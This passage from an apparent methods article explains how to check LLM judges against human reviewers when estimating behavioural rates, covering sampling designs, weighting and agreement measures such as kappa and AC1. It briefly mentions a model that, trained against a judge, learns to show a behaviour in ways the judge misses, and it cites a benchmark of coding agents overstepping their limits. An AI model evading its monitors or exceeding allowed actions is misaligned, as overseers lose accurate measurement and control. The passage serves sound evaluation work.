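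The classifier did worse, with a Cohen's kappa (the equivalent measure for two labellers) of 0.269 against the majority label, or agreement on about 63% of messages under the same assumption. Morabito and colleagues argue that this doesn't threaten their comparison between groups of users, because the classifier wasn't told which group a message came from and its errors could only make the differences look smaller. That holds if it makes the same errors in every group. But its agreement with people ranged from 0.199 to 0.395 depending on the task, so its errors vary with what people write, and the groups wrote differently. The argument also wouldn't apply to an estimate of the rate of collaborative messages.

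Morabito and colleagues could at least measure the problem. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) checked an automatic evaluation system for retail chatbots against 12,980 human-labelled records. Four trained annotators used standard criteria, but only one labelled each record. When the system sorted conversations by topic and purpose, it scored 0.93 on macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every category equal weight.

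With so many labels, chance hardly affects the score. But a score of 0.93 could come from a judge that makes some mistakes and annotators who make none, or the other way round. Kumar M and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate agreement between annotators, and they recommend labelling some records two or three times in future. Labelling 500 of the records a second time would have added only about 4% to the work.

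A language model can't replace a second human reviewer. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, analysed posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Three people labelled a sample of 200 posts, but a single analyst coded another 300, using a language model to help check consistency. The finding that 28% of posts were self-expressive comes from those 300. Human labels settled with a model's help are not fully independent of the kind of system they are supposed to check. Dube and colleagues also reran one of their classifiers with a reworded prompt, and the two runs agreed on 89.8% of items. This shows that the classifier was fairly consistent, but it could have made the same errors in both runs.

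### Ambiguous responses

Evaluators disagree about what to do with a response when reviewers remain divided on it. The options are to take a majority vote, remove the response, label it "unclear", or keep the whole distribution of human labels. Suppose that of 100 responses, 20 clearly show a behaviour, 60 clearly don't, and reviewers disagree about the other 20.

Removing the divided cases gives a rate of 20 in 80, or 25%. It also makes the judge look more accurate, because only easy cases are left. Labelling them "unclear" gives a range from 20% to 40%. A majority vote gives a single number in that range, but with a small panel the number depends partly on who was on it. Evaluators who record the distribution of opinions need another rule to turn it into a rate. If 40% of people would label each divided response positive, averaging their opinions gives 28%, but counting only responses that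 most people would label positive gives 20%.

The majority vote works well when people disagree because someone made a mistake, since the others outvote that person. It works less well when both answers are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such a rating task indeterminate and argue that the yes-or-no question distorts the check. Suppose people often find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a comment, but tend to choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one. If an LLM judge would also accept both answers but tends to pick "toxic", the labels will often differ even though the assessments are the same.

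Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced yes-or-no choices aren't enough to determine which answers reviewers found reasonable, even if nobody makes a mistake. They suggest letting reviewers select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option and telling them to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

They then simulated reviewers and judges, and selected judges by different agreement measures. They tested how well the selected judges decided which outputs to block and how well they estimated how common a property was. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the selection more than anything else they varied. But one rating per item was as good as three if the form covered the ambiguous cases. With one rating per item, the decision to block or allow an output differed for 30% of items from what the whole population of reviewers would have decided.

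For their test on real data, Guerdan and colleagues used ratings of online comments from the Civil Comments dataset, with five language models as judges. The dataset combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so they had to assume how many of the people who gave it would also have accepted "toxic". If 30% would have, the judge that agreed most with the majority vote was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the same decisions as people for 55% of comments. Mistral Small agreed less with the majority vote but made the same decisions as people for 84% of comments. The paper's headline result, that the usual method can select a judge that performs 34% worse, comes from this comparison.

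But if none of those people would have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on only 6%. The majority vote selected the better judge, while a measure that used the full distribution selected Mistral Small, so keeping every label is not always safer. The best judge depended on how many of those people would have accepted "toxic". Nobody had collected that number, which is a good reason to ask reviewers about ambiguity directly.

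For most behavioural rates, an "unclear" label seems the best default. It adds almost no work and lets readers see how much the rate depends on cases where reviewers disagree. A full distribution of reviewers' labels needs many more reviewers, but it may be worthwhile where experts disagree for good reasons, as with the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

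Researchers often excuse a judge's low score by pointing out that people don't agree much either. Morabito and colleagues call human agreement "the practical ceiling" for an automated scorer on subjective criteria. They were writing about a second judge, GPT-5, which scored the pictures, job application messages and funny acronyms that people had made with the chatbot. Their own results and those of Zhang and colleagues include cases above the supposed ceiling:

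| What people judged | Agreement among people | Agreement between the automatic label and people's combined label |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an agent solved its task | 0.477 | 0.318 |
| Whether an agent noticed the problem | 0.569 | 0.739 |
| Whether a message was collaborative | 0.506 | 0.269 |
| Quality of a picture | 0.387 | 0.575 |
| Quality of an application message | 0.280 | 0.171 |
| Quality of an acronym | 0.226 | 0.156 |

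(The first three rows are kappas and the last three are rank correlations.)

The two columns aren't directly comparable because the first compares individual reviewers with each other, while the second compares the judge with a majority or average, in which some individual errors cancel out. Suppose every response has a correct label and three reviewers each choose it 85% of the time, making their mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree on about 75% of responses, but the majority label will be correct on about 94%, so a perfect judge would agree with the majority about 94% of the time.

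Suppose instead that reviewers always agree on half of the responses, and the other half are so ambiguous that each reviewer's label is a coin toss. Two reviewers again agree on 75% of responses, but no judge can expect to match the majority on more than 75%, because it can only guess the labels of the ambiguous half. The ceiling claim is right in this case and wrong in the first, although the reviewers agree equally often in both. Adjudication helps to tell the cases apart, because people correct slips when they reread a response but still disagree when the response is ambiguous. The message classifier's estimated 63% is below both limits, so disagreement among people doesn't explain all of its errors.

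Agreement can also go above 94% in the first case, up to 100%, if the judge reproduces the majority's mistakes. This could happen if developers trained the judge on labels from the same reviewers.

### Comparing the judge with another reviewer

A fairer comparison measures how well the automatic judge and a human annotator each agree with the same group of other annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test that does this with at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 items.

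The evaluator sets aside one annotator, say Ann, and checks for each item whether her label or the judge's matches the labels of more of the remaining annotators. A tie counts as a success for both. The judge beats Ann if its success rate is significantly higher than her success rate minus a margin, which allows for the higher cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The evaluator repeats the comparison for every other annotator, correcting for multiple tests, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of all the annotators.

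They tried the test on ten datasets with six language models from 2024 or earlier. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results also varied within a dataset. When labelling images of skin lesions, the models passed the test on questions about colour but struggled with shape.

The test shows whether a judge is about as good as one more reviewer from the same group, so a judge can pass with inaccurate labels if the group is poor. On a task with 16 categories of relationship between words, GPT-4o passed although it matched the crowd workers' majority on only 38% of items. The workers agreed with each other only 33% of the time. On a comparison of chatbot conversations, GPT-4o failed although it matched the experts' majority on 68% of items.

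Rare behaviours cause a worse problem. Suppose one of 100 random responses shows the behaviour, and three reviewers label all 100 correctly. A judge that never flags anything ties with each reviewer on 99 responses and loses on one. With a margin of 0.1, it counts as beating all three and passes the test. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels, which evaluators of rare behaviours would need.

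The original test was also designed for data in which the same people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends it to data in which different people label different items, as in the RITE review, where the three reviewers changed from run to run. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and a few human labels for each, replaces one of those labels with the judge's, and compares agreement before and after the replacement. The judge passes if it doesn't lower agreement by more than a set margin. About 100 items were often enough. Neither test would work on the retail chatbot data, because each record has only one human label.

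Even a judge that passes can distort a behavioural rate if most of its errors go in the same direction. In 22 of the 24 disagreements in the RITE review over whether the agent had solved its task, the majority of reviewers said it had and the judge said it had not.

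## Which responses should people review?

A judge can wrongly flag a response or wrongly pass one, so reviewers have to read some responses that it flagged and some that it passed. The share of each affects how accurate the estimate is. It also affects how the estimate should be calculated, because the sample may contain a larger share of flagged responses than the full set.

### Reviewing only the flagged responses

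Reading only the flagged responses is the cheapest check, and Schwinn and colleagues chose it to save money. In the invented example, reviewers confirmed the behaviour in 150 of 200 flagged responses, which suggests that about 4,500 of the 6,000 flagged responses show it. This puts the judge's precision at about 75% and gives a rough minimum of 4.5% for the behavioural rate.

Reviewing only flagged responses gives no information about the other 94,000. If the judge missed nothing, 4.5% of all responses show the behaviour and the judge's sensitivity is 100%. If one in ten of the unflagged responses shows the behaviour, the rate is 13.9% and the sensitivity is 32%. Reviewers would confirm the same 150 responses in both cases, and even reading all 6,000 flagged responses wouldn't show which case is true.

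The problem gets worse if a developer uses the judge during training. The model may learn to show the behaviour in ways the judge doesn't recognise, so the number of confirmed cases would fall even though the behaviour is as common as before.

### Weighting the counts

In the example, reviewers also read 200 unflagged responses and found the behaviour in 2. Flagged responses make up 6% of the full set and unflagged ones 94%, so the estimated behavioural rate is

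0.06 × 0.75 + 0.94 × 0.01 = 0.045 + 0.0094 = 5.44%.

Statisticians call each separately sampled group a stratum. With two or more strata, the estimate for the full set is the sum of the rates found in each stratum, each multiplied by that stratum's share of the set. If reviewers read a random sample of responses from each stratum, the estimate is right on average, however many they read from each.

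Another way to do the calculation is to give each reviewed response a sampling weight, the number of responses it represents. A reviewed response represents 6,000/200 = 30 responses if it was flagged and 94,000/200 = 470 if it was not.

| | Reviewed | Weight | Estimated number in the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, behaviour present | 150 | 30 | 4,500 |
| Flagged, behaviour absent | 50 | 30 | 1,500 |
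| Unflagged, behaviour present | 2 | 470 | 940 |
| Unflagged, behaviour absent | 198 | 470 | 93,060 |

The evaluator can estimate sensitivity and specificity from the last column. Of the estimated 5,440 responses that show the behaviour, the judge flagged 4,500, a sensitivity of about 83%. Of the estimated 94,560 that don't, it passed 93,060, a specificity of about 98%.

Ignoring the weights would give very different estimates. The reviewers found the behaviour in 152 responses, of which the judge had flagged 150, for an apparent sensitivity of 98.7%. The judge had passed 198 of the 248 responses without the behaviour, for an apparent specificity of about 80%. Because half of the sample came from the flagged 6% of responses, misses look much rarer than they are and false flags look much more common.

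An evaluator can catch this mistake quickly by comparing the raw rate with the specificity. With a specificity of 80%, the raw rate should be about 20% or more, but it was only 6%. Putting the unweighted figures into the usual correction would give a behavioural rate of −18%.

Precision doesn't need weights, because all the responses used to calculate it come from one stratum. Sensitivity does need them, and the estimate of 83% depends heavily on the two misses. It would be 91% if the reviewers had found one miss and 76% if they had found three.

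### What a balanced sample can estimate

Evaluators often review equal numbers of responses for each of the judge's possible labels. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) did this in *The Personalization Mirage*, a study of how often chatbots make up details about their users. They gave twelve models three facts about an invented person and asked for text such as a dating profile or a description of the person's home. A judge, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the 143,616 claims in the replies into four classes: grounded in the facts, reasonable inference, stereotype, and fabricated. It put 41.8% of the claims in the last two classes, which count as over-inference. One person then labelled 400 claims, 100 from each of the judge's classes, without seeing the judge's labels.

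This design is good for measuring precision in each class. The annotator agreed with the judge on 99 of the 100 "grounded" claims, 79 of the "reasonable" ones, 85 of the "stereotype" ones and 96 of the "fabricated" ones. A simple random sample of 400 would have contained only about 43 claims that the judge labeled "stereotype".

Sun and colleagues report that the judge's recall for fabricated claims was 84.2%, because it had labelled 96 of the annotator's 114 fabricated claims as fabricated. This figure gives every class equal weight, although the classes differ in size. According to the paper's breakdown by task, the judge put about 35% of all claims in the "reasonable" class and only 11% in the "stereotype" class. Weighting by class size raises recall for fabricated claims to about 88% and lowers recall for stereotypes from 90% to about 75%. Recall for stereotypes falls because the annotator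 found five stereotypes among the 100 "reasonable" claims, and each of those five represents about 500 claims.

The weights also change the study's main result. The annotator saw over-inference in none of the "grounded" claims, 14 of the "reasonable" ones, 94 of the "stereotype" ones and all 100 of the "fabricated" ones. Weighting these counts by class size gives a rate of about 46% of all claims, four points above the judge's figure. Sampling error is about 2.4 points either way, or somewhat more if claims from the same reply tend to be alike, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But there was only one annotator, so the extra cases could be the annotator's mistakes rather than the judge's. The unweighted share, 208 of 400 or 52%, doesn't estimate the rate among all claims, because half of the sample was deliberately drawn from the judge's two over-inference classes.

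### Dividing 400 reviews

Suppose the evaluators in the invented example can review 400 responses but haven't yet decided which ones. The most straightforward choice is a simple random sample of all 100,000 responses. Every response then has the same chance of being selected, so the evaluators can calculate the rate, sensitivity and specificity directly from the counts.

Such a sample contains 24 flagged responses on average, and usually between 15 and 33. Three quarters of the flagged responses show the behaviour, compared with 1% of the others, so a sample with 33 flagged responses will probably overstate the rate. The margin (half the width of a 95% interval) is 1.96 × √(0.0544 × 0.9456/400), or about 2.2 percentage points.

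Sampling each stratum separately removes this source of error. Write W for a stratum's share of the full set, p for the rate in that stratum, and m for the number of its responses that people review. The margin is then

1.96 × √(sum over strata of W² × p(1 − p)/m).

There are three common rules for choosing m. Let n be the total number of reviews, H the number of strata, and S = √(p(1 − p)) the standard deviation of the labels within a stratum.

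- Proportional allocation: m = n × W
- Equal allocation: m = n/H
- Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman: m = n × WS/(sum of WS over all strata)

Neyman allocation gives the smallest margin for the overall rate. It assigns more reviews to a stratum that is large or has mixed labels, because reviewing many responses with nearly all the same label adds little information. In the example, WS (the stratum's share of responses times the standard deviation of its labels) is 0.06 × 0.433 = 0.026 for the flagged stratum and 0.94 × 0.0995 = 0.0935 for the unflagged one, so about 22% of the reviews go to flagged responses.

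| Design | Flagged / unflagged reviews | Margin for the rate | Margin for precision | Misses reviewers would find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 24 / 376 | 2.2 points | 17 points | 3.8 |
| Proportional | 24 / 376 | 1.4 points | 17 points | 3.8 |
| Equal | 200 / 200 | 1.35 points | 6 points | 2 |
| Neyman | 87 / 313 | 1.2 points | 9 points | 3.1 |

(These margins use the normal approximation, which is rough when reviewers find only a few misses.)

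Proportional allocation takes the same reviewing effort as a simple random sample and, on average, splits the reviews between flagged and unflagged responses in the same way. Its margin of error is smaller, though, and a simple random sample would need about 1,000 reviews to match it. Evaluators who have already drawn a simple random sample can still get most of this benefit by calculating the rate separately for the flagged and unflagged responses in the sample, then weighting the two rates by 6% and 94%, the shares of all responses that the judge did and did not flag.

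Equal allocation is slightly better than proportional allocation for estimating the overall rate and far better for estimating precision. It is worse for studying the judge's misses, because reviewers would find about two misses instead of nearly four.

Neyman allocation depends on the rates within each stratum, which the evaluators are doing the review to find out. They don't need to know these rates exactly, because any split with between 50 and 150 flagged responses gives a margin close to 1.2 points.

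A very wrong guess does more harm. Suppose the evaluators trust the judge and assume that it misses only 0.01% of unflagged responses instead of 1%. Neyman's formula then assigns 294 reviews to flagged responses and 106 to unflagged ones, and the true margin rises to 1.8 points, worse than with proportional allocation. With so few unflagged responses to read, the reviewers would find no misses in about a third of such samples, which would seem to confirm the evaluators' trust in the judge. The evaluators would then calculate a rate of about 4.5% plus or minus 0.3 points, which excludes the true rate of 5.44%.

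### Strata based on the judge's score

A response that scores just below the judge's cut-off is more likely to be a miss than one that scores near zero, so dividing responses into several strata by score can separate them better than dividing them into two strata by label.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much this helps, using datasets in which people had already labelled every item. They hid the labels, revealed only those for the items each method selected, and compared each method's estimate with the result from the full set of labels.

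Three of the four datasets record which of two responses people preferred: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). Two judges, a Mistral model and a Qwen model, scored every pair. The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, contains the answers of 19 systems to the same 1,000 questions. People had labelled whether the cited evidence supported each answer, and an automatic scorer had rated the same thing.

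Liu and colleagues sorted the items by score into ten strata of about equal size. Where a dataset had natural groups, such as HelpSteer3's four task types, they did this within each group. In the main tests, they revealed labels for a quarter of the items. They measured the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the full human result. Halving this error is roughly equivalent to doubling the number of labels.

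Proportional sampling from the ten strata lowered the error on the preference data by between 7% and 38%, compared with sampling that ignored the scores. On AttributedQA, with only 5% of the answers labelled, the reduction ranged from 32% to 66% depending on the system. The benefit disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores at random, so it came from the relationship between the scores and the human labels.

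Evaluators can also use scores after the review. If the sampled responses happen to have higher scores than the rest of their stratum, the evaluator can adjust the human average downwards, which is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. Without score strata, this correction reduced the error by as much as 38%. With the ten strata in place, even the best possible linear correction, calculated from every human label, reduced it by only another 1.00% to 5.27%, so stratifying and correcting mostly use the same information. In practice, evaluators have to estimate the correction from their sample, and on the preference data the main corrections that Liu and colleagues estimated this way slightly increased the error.

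### Strata based on the model or the test condition

A judge may make more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's. An evaluator who wants a separate rate for each model should therefore have people review both flagged and unflagged responses from every model.

The check in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used 15 items from each of nine models for each type of score, so that whichever model gave the most borderline answers wouldn't dominate the sample. The researchers spread these items evenly over the judge's score levels and then across scientific fields. They warn that the resulting statistics describe the judge's reliability on this sample, which deliberately includes many borderline cases, not its average agreement with experts over all the output.

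Fifteen items per model can reveal a judge that fails badly on one model, but not much else. If the judge labels all 15 correctly, its error rate on that model could still be as high as 18%.

Proportional allocation has a similar limit when there are many strata. In *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2026) had GPT-5 label 99,406 uses of the verb "consider" in American texts from the 1820s to the 2010s. The model had to decide whether each use expressed a judgement about something, as in considering a person intelligent. The researchers divided the uses by decade and genre into about 85 strata and checked 1,454 uses, drawn in proportion to stratum size.

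GPT-5 was right on 1,440 of the sampled lines, or 99.04%. The sample was proportional, so every line has about the same weight and this percentage needs no adjustment. The lowest accuracy in any stratum was 91.30%, which is what 2 errors in 23 lines would give. But strata contributed only about 17 lines on average, and 17 correct lines out of 17 are compatible with an error rate of up to 16%. Although the check is strong evidence about the whole collection, it is therefore weak evidence about a small part of it, such as newspapers in the 1850s.

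Their design didn't need to stratify by GPT-5's label because GPT-5 had classed about 45% of the lines as evaluative, so a proportional sample contains plenty of both kinds. But if the judge flagged a behaviour in 1% of responses, a sample of 1,454 stratified only by test condition would include about 15 flagged responses.

### Using the judge's confidence to choose where to look

Evaluators don't know the variation within each stratum before the review, so they might predict it from the judge's scores. If the judge gives a response a 98% probability of showing the behaviour, the predicted variance is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a response at 50%. With these predictions, Neyman's formula assigns most reviews to responses with probabilities near 50%.

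Liu and colleagues compared this rule with proportional allocation, keeping everything else the same. The rule reduced the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, by up to 49.5%, and increased it for the other six, by up to 71.7%. On the preference data, the effects were smaller, from a 7% reduction to a 4% increase.

The system with the largest reduction helps explain why the results varied so much. People had given every answer in its five lowest strata the same label, so reviews there were wasted and moving them to other strata helped.

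For the system with the largest increase, the automatic scores in the top stratum were almost 1, but people accepted only 77% of the answers there. The rule predicted almost no variation in that stratum, so it cut the number of reviews from 25 to 5. With 100 answers in the stratum, that cut made the stratum's contribution to the squared error more than six times as large.

The rule fails where the judge is confident and often wrong. This can happen even when the judge's overall accuracy is high, because the rule depends on the scores identifying the strata where human labels vary. When Liu and colleagues made the judges more confident, the error increased in 26 of 27 tests. Making them less confident reduced the error in 20 and usually moved the allocation closer to proportional.

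The rule can work well when the predictions are good. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small Qwen model to help decide which exam questions to label when estimating the accuracy of a larger one. Compared with unstratified sampling, equal and proportional allocation each reduced the error by about 9%. The approximate Neyman rule reduced it by about 16%, close to what perfect knowledge of the variances would have achieved. The small model may have been a good guide because it came from the same family as the larger one, so many of the same questions were probably difficult for both models.

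*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly assigns fewer human reviews to the strata where the judge predicts human ratings best. This saves the most human reviews when the judge predicts ratings well in some strata and poorly in others. Evaluators can only learn how well it predicts in each stratum from earlier human labels on similar responses, and those labels become unreliable as a guide if the model or the judge changes.

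Equal allocation does not depend on these predictions, but it ignores the size of the strata. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) divides outputs by confidence score and points out that scores often bunch together. If most outputs fall into one or two strata, equal allocation assigns too many reviews to the small strata and too few to the large ones.

Reducing the error for each model also doesn't guarantee a better comparison between models. On AttributedQA, with 250 labels per system, the confidence-based rule reduced the error for most systems, but it identified the best of the 19 systems 97.21% of the time, compared with 99.07% for proportional allocation. Changing the allocation can make errors on shared questions cancel out less between systems. The confidence-based rule also made the estimates for some of the top systems less accurate.

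### Learning the allocation from a pilot

Another option is to start with a pilot review, measure the variation in each stratum, and use the results to allocate the remaining reviews. Liu and colleagues tried this with at least a fifth of the labels in the pilot. They then averaged all the labels in each stratum, including those from the pilot.

On all 19 AttributedQA systems, the allocation learned from the pilot gave a larger error than the one based on scores alone. An allocation halfway between the two gave a smaller error than the score-based one on 17 of the 19 systems, with a median reduction of about 7%. On the preference data, the halfway allocation helped in only one of eight tests.

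The confidence intervals were less reliable, however. For the compromise, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88.09% to 93.54% of the time, depending on the system. With the allocation learned entirely from the pilot, they contained it 75.24% to 91.22% of the time. With the score-based allocation, which didn't depend on human labels, they contained it 93.75% to 95.08% of the time.

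Part of the problem is bias, as the invented example shows. Suppose a pilot includes 50 unflagged responses. There is a 60% chance that reviewers find no misses among them. If so, Neyman's formula assigns no more reviews to that stratum, and the estimate stays at zero. If they find one miss, the estimate is 2%, twice the true figure, and the formula assigns many more reviews, which tend to bring the estimate back towards 1%. The final estimate is therefore too low on average, because further reviews tend to correct the high estimates but not the estimates of zero.

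The width of the intervals is also unreliable, because a variance calculated from a few labels is usually too small and occasionally far too large. For a related method without the bias, the average estimated variance was about right, but the median was only 55% to 75% of the true value, so most of the intervals were too narrow. Liu and colleagues confirmed that both problems lowered coverage for the allocation learned entirely from the pilot. Using the true variance raised coverage to between 86.76% and 95.06%, and removing the bias as well brought it to about 95% for every system. Both corrections require all the human labels, so evaluators can't use them to avoid the problem.

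### A simple starting design

Liu and colleagues recommend that evaluators who have scores but no earlier human labels divide the responses into five to ten strata by score, sample from each stratum in proportion to its size, and take the weighted average of the human labels. The evaluators fix the strata and the number of reviews in each before anyone reads a response. This avoids the expense of a pilot and the bias from reusing its labels, and an overconfident judge can't make the method go badly wrong.

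Small labeling budgets need fewer strata. Dividing each of HelpSteer3's four groups into ten gives 40 strata, and with 100 labels, 30 of them would get only two labels each. With the Qwen judge's scores, five strata per group gave a smaller error than ten. Setting the allocation in advance doesn't make the intervals reliable when strata have so few labels, so merging small strata is usually worth the slight loss of detail.

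The recommendation needs one change for rare behaviours, because Liu and colleagues worked with preferences and answer quality, where both outcomes were common. If a judge flags only 0.5% of responses, a proportional sample of 400 would include two flagged responses, too few to measure precision. A reasonable solution is to set a minimum number of flagged responses to review, spread the other reviews over the unflagged strata in proportion to their size, and use the sampling weights to calculate the rate. In the invented example, reviewing 100 flagged and 300 unflagged responses would give a margin of about 1.2 points for the rate and 8.5 points for precision. That is almost as good as Neyman's split, and it doesn't require guessing how often the judge misses the behaviour.

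## Which agreement measures show whether the labels are good enough?

After the review, each response in the review sample has two labels, one from the judge and one from people. Many papers summarise how well the two match with a single number called an agreement coefficient. Several coefficients are in common use, and for the same set of labels one can be close to 0 while another is close to 1.

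### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of responses that both labellers give the same label. In the invented example, the judge and the reviewers agree on 150 flagged responses and 198 unflagged ones, or 348 of 400 (87%). When the sample is weighted to represent the full set of 100,000 responses, the estimated agreement is 97.6% (97,560 responses).

A judge that never flags anything would agree with people almost as often. It would be wrong about the estimated 5,440 responses that show the behaviour and right about the other 94,560, so its agreement would be 94.6%. When a behaviour is rare, two labellers agree on most responses simply because both usually give the common label.

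Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement. Write p_e for the agreement expected if each labeller used each label as often as before, but independently of the other labeller. Then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement no better than independent labelling, and negative for anything worse. The judge that never flags labels every response "absent", and people give that label to 94.56% of responses, so the observed agreement and p_e are both 0.9456 and kappa is 0. Kappa was also 0.000 for some sets of items labelled by people in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, because one annotator had given every item the common label.

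The example judge's kappa differs between the review sample and the full set. In the review sample, the judge flagged half of the responses and people found the behaviour in 38%. This gives p_e = 0.50 × 0.38 + 0.50 × 0.62 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.37/0.50 = 0.74. In the full set, the judge flagged 6% of responses, and an estimated 5.44% show the behaviour. This gives p_e = 0.06 × 0.0544 + 0.94 × 0.9456 = 0.892, and kappa is about 0.77.

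The two kappas happen to be close here, but only the weighted one describes agreement across the full set. The unweighted one describes agreement in the sample, half of which the evaluators drew from responses the judge had flagged.

The weighted kappa is also quite uncertain, because it depends on the two missed responses the reviewers found. It would be 0.81 with one miss and 0.74 with three. Evaluators can compute an interval by bootstrapping, as long as they resample within each stratum. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares the labels two models gave to research papers, uses 2,000 such resamples.

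### Why kappa falls when a behaviour is rare

Kappa depends on how common the behaviour is as well as on how accurate the judge is. Take a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.98, and change only the behavioural rate:

| Behavioural rate | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.0% | 50.0% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 97.2% | 81.4% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 97.9% | 96.2% | 0.46 |
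| 0.1% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.08 |

Kappa's numerator, p_o − p_e, equals 2 × behavioural rate × (1 − behavioural rate) × J, where J is Youden's J. At a rate of 50%, kappa equals J, which is 0.88 here. As the rate approaches zero, so do the numerator and kappa. The denominator stays at about 0.02 or more because the judge still flags 2% of the responses that don't show the behaviour.

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. The low kappa is informative, although many papers treat it as a defect in the measure. At a behavioural rate of 0.1%, only about 4% of this judge's flags would be correct, and a kappa of 0.08 describes those flags more fairly than 98% agreement does. It is a mistake to compare kappas from sets with different behavioural rates as if they measured only the judge's skill.

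Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the paradox among human labellers in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, which tested whether models that can read images describe politically sensitive pictures in line with the government's official narrative. Three experts labelled the same 200 responses. Pairs of experts agreed 97.3% of the time on whether the model had refused, with an average kappa of 0.72. They agreed 99.0% of the time on whether the response was in the same language as the prompt, but kappa was only about 0.17.

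The percentages imply that the experts were divided on eight responses for refusal and only three for language. But about 5% of their refusal labels were positive, while only four of their 600 language labels recorded a switch to another language. No response got that label from all three experts. Whether agreement is reported as 99% or 0.17, the sample contains almost no evidence about whether the experts would recognise a real switch. To find out, the evaluators would need a sample with more switches.

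A low kappa can also be wrongly blamed on a label's rarity when the judge doesn't work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether AI coding agents overstep their limits, and compares several judges with human annotators. For Gemini 3 Flash, kappa was 0.85 on the metric for reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare types of violation. The paper attributes such negative values largely to the kappa paradox.

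But rarity alone can only push kappa towards zero, not below it. Kappa always has the same sign as J, so a negative value means that, in this sample, the judge flagged a smaller share of the real violations than of the harmless cases. It may have missed every violation. Missing all of them could be bad luck if there were only two, but if there were twenty, the judge would be useless for finding violations. The counts would show which is the case. The published average of 0.30 over four metrics makes the problem harder to see.

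Kappa is undefined when both labellers give the same one label to every item, because the formula then divides zero by zero. *Whose Safety?* leaves it undefined in this case, but *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed about all 14 models. Those raters must have given every model the same score, because complete agreement gives a kappa of 1 whenever the labels vary. A 0 in a table can therefore mean either that the labellers agreed no more than chance would predict or that they gave every item the same label.

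### The case for and against Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet developed an alternative called AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. If q is the average of the two labellers' shares of positive labels, then

p_e = 2 × q × (1 − q).

Gwet assumes that labellers are certain about some items and guess at random between the two labels for the rest. When at least one labeller guesses, they agree half the time. Nobody can observe the share of items that involve a guess, so Gwet approximates it as 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when the labels are evenly split and 0 when they are all the same. The chance term, p_e, is half of that share. For the full set in the invented example, q is 0.0572 and p_e is 0.108, so AC1 is about 0.97.

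In the handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, Gwet argues that kappa's chance term is a probability of agreement only if the labellers work independently of the truth and of each other. When two people give matching labels because they both recognise the behaviour, he thinks the term has no particular meaning. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that Gwet's own chance term can't exceed 0.5. Kappa's chance term approaches 1 when one label dominates, so a few disagreements can change kappa a lot.

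Some evidence also suggests that AC1 is more stable. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which it often varied less from sample to sample than several forms of kappa. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) compared the two measures on interviews that psychiatrists and others held with 67 patients. Gwet, who co-wrote the study, cites it as evidence that AC1 overcomes most of kappa's limitations. Yang and colleagues chose AC1 as their main measure for the same reason, and obtained values of 0.97 for refusal and 0.99 for language.

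Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2q(1 − q), which AC1 subtracts as chance agreement, is the probability that two independent labellers with the same labelling frequency will disagree. As one label becomes more common, chance agreement rises, but AC1 subtracts less for it. In their example, two raters each label 90% of cases positive, so they agree on at least 80% of cases even if their negative labels never coincide. At that minimum, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

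In the invented example, AC1 barely separates the real judge from the one that never flags:

| Labels compared with people's | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, review sample | 87% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Judge, weighted to the full set | 97.6% | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| A judge that never flags, full set | 94.6% | 0 | 0.94 |

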